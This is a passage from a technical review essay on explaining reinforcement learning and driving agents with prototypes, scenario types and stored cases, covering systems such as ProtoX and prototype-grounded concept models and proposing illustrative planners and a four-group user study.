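CW-Net's scenario types only partly fit the rule side of this debate. A person who uses a rule can state its condition, but CW-Net learned "approaching stopped vehicle" from labelled scenes, and nobody can read a condition off the trained classifier. Even where the label has an exact definition, such as being within three metres of another vehicle, the classifier only learned to approximate it. The scenario type CW-Net shows an operator is like the category "quarter" in the coin experiment, rather than the rule "quarters are all one size".

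In RULEX and ATRIUM, rules and exemplars are alternative ways of reaching the same category, whereas on a dashboard a scenario type would name the category and a stored scene would serve as a reason for it. A designer therefore can't use findings about when people switch from rules to exemplars to decide when to display a type and when to display a scene.

PW-Net is closer to its psychological counterpart, the exemplar model. Both compute a similarity that falls with distance, and PW-Net's learned projections do roughly what the attention weights do in the exemplar model. However, an exemplar model adds up the influence of every remembered case (in the table, the queue and the lorry both count towards stopping), while PW-Net may have just one prototype per action.

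The coin experiment suggests that, with that kind of display, the similarity an operator reports between a stored scene and the road may differ from the score the agent acts on. Defenders of the exemplar model explain Rips's result by arguing that the similarity people report when asked is not the similarity they use to categorise, because attention and sensitivity change with the task.

A larger gap in the argument is that all these experiments test how people categorise, not what helps them understand someone else's decision. A driver might recognise a dangerous junction by remembering similar junctions and still find a written warning more useful than a photograph of one. Nosofsky and Palmeri observe that people strongly feel they are forming rules when they learn categories, but call this evidence subjective. A rule might therefore seem a natural explanation even to someone who categorises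 by exemplars.

Based on the beetle study, researchers could test explanations that name the scenario type in ordinary situations and show a stored scene in exceptional ones. The study's participants remembered the exceptions much better than the ordinary beetles. But they learned over 240 trials with feedback, whereas an operator may see an unusual scene once, for a few seconds, while watching the road. The best balance between the two kinds of explanation may also vary between operators, since *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* reports that some people consistently look for rules while others memorise individual items.

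## Systems that could reason over both

Among systems that explain reinforcement learning agents, *ProtoX* comes closest to combining categories with cases. Each of its scenarios covers many situations and has one real state to represent it, but the scenarios have no names.

### How ProtoX groups situations

ProtoX is a separate network that learns to copy an agent from 30,000 recorded states, each paired with the agent's action. It needs no access to the agent's internals or to the game, so it can explain agents that PW-Net can't wrap. But its explanations describe the copy rather than the agent itself.

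Training deals with visual similarity first. Nobody had labelled which frames look alike, so the researchers relied on time, since frames a moment apart usually look much the same. Each training example contains four states:

- *s*, the state to compare with the others
- *s*⁺, a state from about the same time, in which the agent took the same action
- *s*⁻, a state from about the same time, in which the agent took a different action
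- *s*⁻⁻, a state from another part of the game

An encoder turns each state into a latent vector. With *D* as the squared distance between two vectors, training reduces this loss:

*L* = max(*D*(*s*, *s*⁺) − *D*(*s*, *s*⁻) + *m*₁, 0) + max(*D*(*s*, *s*⁺) − *D*(*s*⁻, *s*⁻⁻) + *m*₂, 0)

The term with *m*₁ is zero when *s*⁻ is at least *m*₁ farther from *s* than *s*⁺ is. In *Super Mario Bros.*, this term trains the encoder to separate the frame in which Mario is still running from the nearly identical frame in which he starts to jump. The term with *m*₂ separates states from different parts of the game.

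After this stage, the states closest to a picture of Mario jumping over a hole were other pictures of him jumping over a hole. The encoder placed the green pipe elsewhere because it looks quite different, although the agent jumps over both. ProtoX therefore freezes the encoder and adds a linear layer *A* that can move such states closer together. A penalty, ‖*A*ᵀ*A* − *I*‖², limits how much the layer can rearrange them. The penalty is zero only when *A* keeps every distance the same, as a rotation does, so bringing the pipe and the hole closer together always incurs some penalty. With the layer added, ProtoX counted the pipe among the states most similar to the hole.

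To choose an action *a*, ProtoX adds up evidence from all its prototypes:

evidence(*a*) = Σₖ *w*ₖₐ exp(−0.05 *d*ₖ)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance to prototype *k*, and *w*ₖₐ is a learned weight, which can be negative. The agent takes the action with the most evidence. Suppose the hole prototype has a weight of 20 for jumping, and Mario is standing in front of a pipe. At a distance of 40, the prototype adds 2.7 to the evidence for jumping. If the linear layer cuts the distance to 20, the prototype adds 7.4. The user sees a hole given as a reason for jumping at a pipe, and may infer that the agent treats both as obstacles.

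The researchers deliberately started with more prototypes than ProtoX needed, using 350 for the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* When they replaced each prototype with its nearest real state, many became duplicates. They merged the duplicates and added up their weights. This left 17 prototypes and did not change the evidence for any action.

The table shows how often ProtoX chose the same action as the agent, across all states and in only those where the agent changed its action. The figure after each slash is for a black-box network trained on the same recordings.

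| Game | All states | When the action changes | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% / 95% | 84% / 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest (an underwater shooting game) | 96% / 98% | 87% / 99% | 42 |
| Super Mario Bros., level 1-1 | 93% / 99% | 94% / 97% | 17 |
| Super Mario Bros., level 8-3 | 95% / 99% | 89% / 99% | 12 |

Agreement when the action changes is more informative than overall agreement, because a copy can score well overall by repeating the last action. In *Seaquest*, ProtoX missed 13% of the changes and the black-box copy missed 1%. Users are most likely to want an explanation when the action changes, and about one in eight of ProtoX's explanations at those moments would be for an action the agent did not take.

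The researchers also used ProtoX to diagnose a Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first Goomba, a walking enemy. ProtoX matched the moment of the collision to a prototype from the start of the level, where the road is clear. They then covered the prototype patch by patch to see which parts affected the similarity. Only the sky seemed to matter, so they concluded that the agent was looking only at the sky.

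This conclusion goes further than the test allows. The test measured what affected ProtoX's similarity, and ProtoX has its own encoder. An agent that never jumps behaves the same way with or without a Goomba, so ProtoX could copy it without registering the Goomba. The agent's own network might have detected the Goomba and failed to respond, which an engineer would fix differently from a failure to detect it.

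Some *Seaquest* prototypes were hard to interpret for another reason. The agent had learned to fire at enemies before they appeared on the screen, so the pictures showed a submarine shooting at nothing. A name such as "enemy about to enter" would have helped, but ProtoX cannot supply one.

### Giving the cases names

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* presents prototypes as a complement to named concepts, because concept-based explanations are not grounded in particular training examples. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) provides that grounding in an image classifier by making every named concept depend on pictures that a person can inspect.

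Their classifier works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the separate objects in a scene.
2. The classifier compares each part with its prototypes and assigns each prototype a probability.
3. Each prototype carries a list of concepts, and the part takes its concepts from the prototypes it matches.
4. A final network predicts the answer from the concepts alone.

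The links between prototypes and concepts form a table that a person can read. One row for a model of celebrity faces has a picture of some hair beside "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". Reading the table by concept gives a definition. If only two prototypes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, carry the concept "red", then for this model:

red = (looks like *x*₁) or (looks like *x*₂)

Colamonaco and colleagues also guard against hidden information. They round each concept to yes or no, which prevents leakage through graded scores, and they compute each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain anything the picture doesn't. The picture could still contain details too faint for a person to see.

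Each cell of the table gives the figure for an ordinary concept bottleneck first, then the figure for the model with prototypes.

| Images | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits (add them up) | 99.2% / 99.2% | 99.6% / 99.7% |
| Birds (name the species) | 89.9% / 90.0% | 63.6% / 63.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3% / 78.5% | 84.0% / 83.0% |

Using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on digits and birds and reduced it a little on faces. In a separate test on images of simple objects, accuracy rose with the number of prototypes, but a longer table of prototypes takes more work to check.

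The model's main advantage is that people can repair it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a version on digits with some wrong labels, so a picture of a 1 might be labelled with the concept "5". Removing the wrong prototypes raised accuracy on the concepts from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting the labels instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. In an ordinary bottleneck, a mistake is spread across the network's weights, so an engineer can't simply delete it.

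A digit is an easy case, though, because anyone can tell whether the picture matches the label. The evidence that people can also check the faces is a selection of rows where the concepts are clearly visible. Colamonaco and colleagues did not measure whether people who read the table could predict the model's mistakes.

*CoProNN* (2024) also tries to combine concepts with examples, in this case to explain an image classifier's choice of species. In a survey of 34 people, about 59% said they understood the explanations without further instructions. Participants also tended to classify more accurately with the explanations than with the classifier's prediction alone. This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from combining concepts with examples.

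*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) describes a driving system that uses types to decide which past cases are relevant. The system turns a dashcam video of a near-accident into a short description and one of seven risk types, such as "conflict with pedestrian". It then searches a library for past events of the same type with similar descriptions. A large language model reads the present event and the retrieved cases, then recommends one of eight manoeuvres, such as emergency braking, with a written justification.

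The researchers tested types and cases separately. They first gave five language models the correct risk type without any cases, on 1,000 videos. Agreement with the human drivers' actions rose only slightly for four models, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. It fell from 89.4% to 88.5% for Phi-4, which did much worse in conflicts with a vehicle in the next lane.

The case library held 900 of the videos, and the other 100 were used for testing. Similar cases of the same risk type always helped more than random ones, and a single random case often made a model less accurate than no case. Adding similar cases, up to the limit of five, generally improved decisions, but DeepSeek-R1 got worse as the number grew. With 100 test videos, differences of two or three points between settings could easily be due to chance.

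The experiment can't show whether restricting the search by type was useful, because the similar cases matched the present event in both type and description, while the random ones need not have matched in either. The researchers also checked every risk type and description by hand, so the results don't show what would happen without these checks. The phantom stopped vehicle was a mistake at that stage, and a system that retrieved cases by type would have followed it with several examples of real stopped vehicles.

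The retrieved cases affect the manoeuvre because the language model takes them as input. But no one can calculate from the text how much each case counted, and the written justification may not reflect how the model actually chose the manoeuvre.

### Three planners on an empty road

To see how the choice of design matters, consider the empty road where Motional's car stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. The three planners below are constructions, not published systems, and their numbers are invented. They share the simple reward layer used earlier to illustrate CW-Net:

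*r* = 1 − *S* + 2*AS* − 0.2*I*

*A* is the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", *I* for "intersection" and *S* for "stopped". *I* is 0.3 throughout, and *S* is 0.1 for the trajectory "keep going" and 0.9 for "stop". The car stops when *A* is above 0.5.

#### Types decide, and a case is shown as support

This planner is CW-Net with a picture added to the display. It computes the reward from the type scores, then looks for the recording *k* with the most similar scores:

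*r*ᵢ = *R*′(*c*ᵢ), and the display shows the *k* with the smallest distance between *c*ₖ and *c*

Here *c*ᵢ is the list of scores for trajectory *i*, and *c* is the list for the chosen trajectory. On the empty road, *A* is 0.8. Stopping earns 1.48 and continuing earns 1.00, so the car stops. The display reads "approaching stopped vehicle, 80%" and shows a recorded scene of a van stopped just past a bend.

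The decision depends only on the type scores, so the car would still stop if an engineer deleted the van scene. The scene is therefore not causally faithful, but showing it isn't arbitrary, because a recording with almost the same scores would receive almost the same reward. If the program compared latent vectors instead, it could pick a scene that resembles the road in ways the reward layer never uses.

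Adding cases makes the display more flexible but leaves the driving unchanged. This suits a developer who has already tested the planner and wants to improve its explanations, though a convincing picture could also lead people to trust a false score.

#### Cases determine the type, which determines the action

In this planner, as in Colamonaco and colleagues' classifier, a type has no score of its own. The planner compares the road with stored scenes, and the score is the share of the total similarity that comes from scenes with that label:

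*A* = Σₖ simₖ *y*ₖ / Σₖ simₖ, and then *r*ᵢ = *R*′(*c*ᵢ)

The label *y*ₖ is 1 if scene *k* contains a stopped vehicle ahead and 0 otherwise. To keep the example short, only *A* comes from stored scenes.

| Stored scene | Stopped vehicle ahead? | Similarity to the empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Van halted past a bend, fence on the left | Yes | 7.0 |
| Queue at a junction | Yes | 1.0 |
| Clear bend | No | 1.5 |
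| Clear straight road | No | 0.5 |

The scenes with a stopped vehicle account for 8 of the 10 units of similarity, so *A* is 0.8 and the car stops. The decision now depends on the similarities as well as the type score. The van scene is causally faithful because deleting it would lower *A* to 1/3 and the car would drive on. The display should also show that the van scene supplied 70% of the similarity, because a picture of it alone would leave out the other three scenes.

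An engineer can correct this planner without retraining it. Suppose the engineer stores the empty road with the label "no stopped vehicle". On the next pass, this stored example has a similarity of 9, so *A* is 8/19, or 0.42, and the car drives on.

The correction is safe only if the encoder can tell the empty road from the same road with a van on it. A real van would then raise the similarity to the van scene and lower the similarity to the new one. Otherwise, *A* would stay at 0.42 and the car would drive toward the van. Before adding a case, an engineer would have to check that it doesn't suppress a correct stop.

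Comparing parts of the scene might prevent some of these mistakes. Colamonaco and colleagues' classifier masks everything outside the part it is examining, so a fence outside that part can't count toward "vehicle". Motional's planner receives its scene as a list of objects, so a similar restriction would be possible there. The planner could then report which object matched the van, or that none did.

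The fixed list of types still limits what the planner can do. An engineer who stored a picture of an overturned trailer would have to label it with one of the existing types.

#### Types decide by default, and stored exceptions override them

This planner uses type scores in ordinary situations but gives control to a stored scene when the present one is very close to it. Psychologists' models RULEX and ATRIUM combine rules and remembered cases in a similar way. For trajectory *i*:

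*r*ᵢ = (1 − *g*) *R*′(*c*ᵢ) + *g* *q*ᵢ, with *g* = exp(−*d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest stored exception, and *q*ᵢ is the reward that the exception gives to the trajectory.

*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) describes the nearest published mechanism. Its agent has a neural network that generalises across situations and a small memory for situations that the network evaluates badly. Each entry in the memory holds a state and an estimate of its value, the reward the agent can expect from there. The agent takes a weighted average of the network's estimate and that of the closest entry, giving the entry more weight the closer it is to the current state.

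After training, Blakeman and Mareschal let the agent perform the task once and listed the memories that had supplied more than half of an estimate, each with the action the agent took. In a simple grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, they inspected the best agent's list and judged that it covered the essential turns and left out the routine steps. They also gave the lists to untrained agents, which could use them to learn faster. Their default is an ordinary network with no named types, so the system can explain itself by memories but not by scenario types.

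On the empty road, the constructed planner has no relevant exception at first, so *g* is close to 0 and the false type score stops the car. An engineer then stores the incident as an exception that gives 1.5 to "keep going" and 0 to "stop". On the next pass, *d* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.90. "Keep going" now scores 1.45 and "stop" scores 0.14, so the car drives on.

The decision depends on the type scores, the distance and the exception's rewards. When the stored scene overrides the types, it is causally faithful, but the type label is misleading. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" would still be 80% while the car drove on. The display also needs to show *g*, so that the operator knows the stored scene has overridden the types.

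Showing exceptions only when they have more than half the weight, as Blakeman and Mareschal's lists do, can leave out an exception that reverses the decision. In this example, the exception changes the car's action once *g* passes 0.24. At a distance of 1, *g* is 0.37 and continuing scores higher, 1.18 to 0.94, but the list would omit the exception because its weight is below half.

Of the three planners, only this one can respond properly to a situation that has no named type. An engineer could store the overturned trailer with a high reward for stopping and never decide what type it is. That freedom also makes this planner the riskiest, because an exception can cancel a correct decision to brake as easily as a mistaken one. A developer might let exceptions add braking but require a full retest before any exception removes it, though the phantom stop would then take longer to fix.

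### What "flexibility" might mean

Kenny and colleagues don't define the flexibility they hope to maintain by combining prototypes and types. The constructed planners suggest it could mean learning from new cases without retraining, or acting well in situations that have no name. It could also mean letting the planner use information that the types leave out.

Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks have tried the last of these by adding a side route that carries extra information from the input straight to the final layer. This usually restores the accuracy lost by confining the network to a limited set of concepts, but it also removes the guarantee that the concepts explain the answer.

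Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a network relies on its side route. They run the network once as normal and once with the side route's information replaced by something unrelated to the input, such as an average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. A score of 100% means the network's answers never depend on the side route.

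Networks trained only for accuracy had low scores even when the side route was unnecessary. In one task, adding two handwritten digits, the concepts were the digits themselves and so contained everything the network needed. Networks with a final layer capable of adding the digits still used the side route, because avoiding it would not have improved their accuracy.

Models with a side route can also be worse at recognising concepts. In Colamonaco and colleagues' tests on faces, two such models were slightly more accurate on the task than an ordinary bottleneck (84.8% and 84.7%, against 84.0%), but they recognised the concepts less well (76.8% and 76.3%, against 81.3%). A planner that followed the same pattern would drive a little better but show its operator more wrong concept labels.

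One of those two models, from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), learns a set of logical rules over named concepts, and a neural network picks one rule for each input. The explanation can look complete because the user can read the rule and check the concepts against it, but the user can't see why the network picked that rule over another that would have given a different answer.

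As a remedy, Debot and Marra penalise the network during training whenever its outputs with and without the side route differ. They tested this on a model that classified celebrities in photographs as young or not. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers from the side route. Adding the penalty gave large weights to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty worked less well when the final layer was too simple for the task. Networks that could only add up weighted digit concepts were accurate only when they depended on the side route.

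The planner with stored exceptions can also bypass its types, though it does so using scenes that a person can look at. Engineers could measure how often this matters in the same way, by switching the exceptions off and counting how often the car's choice changes. If it changed in only 2% of decisions, the types alone would not explain those decisions. They could include most of the moments when an operator needs to know what the car is doing, because exceptions exist for the situations that the types handle badly.

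CW-Net may already have some of this flexibility through leakage. If engineers rounded its scores to prevent leakage, the planner might drive worse. Stored cases could then restore some of the lost detail in a form that people can inspect, though nobody has tested this. That possibility is a better argument for combining prototypes and scenario types than the comparison with human reasoning.

### An experiment with four displays

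Determining whether the combination helps would need four groups of people watching the same agent: one shown prototypes, one shown scenario types, one shown both, and one shown neither. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) used this design for two other kinds of explanation, bars that split an agent's expected reward into its sources and heatmaps of what the agent attended to. People who received both understood the agent significantly better than people who received neither.

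That comparison alone can't show that two explanations are better than one. When the researchers separated the effects, the reward bars clearly helped, but the heatmaps had a weaker effect that could have been chance (*p* = 0.086). Most of the benefit of "both" may have come from the bars. A test of prototypes and types would need to compare the group given both with whichever single-explanation group does better.

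Combining two explanations can also change them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined reward bars with summaries of an agent's most important states. Such summaries are usually videos, but the bars differ from state to state, so the study used still images. If the prototype group watched videos and the combined group saw stills, the experiment would compare formats as well as explanations. Every group should see the same pictures and labels, with parts of the display hidden.

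The agent should be the planner that uses cases to determine the scenario type, because its prototypes and types both help produce the action. Hiding either one from people would not change how the car drives or make the remaining explanation less faithful.

Participants would watch recordings that pause a few seconds before the outcome, then estimate the probability that the car will fail, for example by stopping for no reason or heading for a collision. The recordings should include failures on ordinary roads and safe driving in strange conditions, so that participants can't do well by distrusting everything unfamiliar. They should also include failures that neither explanation can reveal, such as a fault in the trajectory generator. An explanation that makes people confident in the wrong cause would score worse on these.

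Asking people to predict what the car will do next also avoids a problem in Kenny and colleagues' online study. They did not ask whether people agreed with the driver's corrected belief, because the explanation more or less stated it. The display would not state what the car will do next. The control group in that study read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations, and the group with neither explanation could read the same sentence.

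Time matters as much as accuracy, because two explanations take longer to read than one. Kenny and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who spent less than ten seconds on a question, which is sensible for an online study, but a safety driver often has less time than that to react. Half of the trials could hide the display after three seconds. If the combined display helped only when people had unlimited time, it would suit engineers investigating a fault but not safety drivers.

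A separate test in simulation should compare the driving performance of the original planner with that of three wrapped versions, one using prototypes, one using types and one using both. All three should learn from the same recordings and drive the same closed-loop scenarios, with progress and at-fault collisions as the main measures. Engineers could then give each version a few corrected cases, where its design allows, and test it again on both the corrected situations and similar ones in which the old behaviour was right. This would show whether learning from new cases helps or mainly introduces new mistakes.

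The study of people would need about 175 participants in each group, or 700 across the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Another group could see the correct type with a random scene of that type. If this group predicted failures as well as the group that saw the matching scene, the benefit would come from having any illustration of the type, and the planner would not need to reason over cases to provide one.
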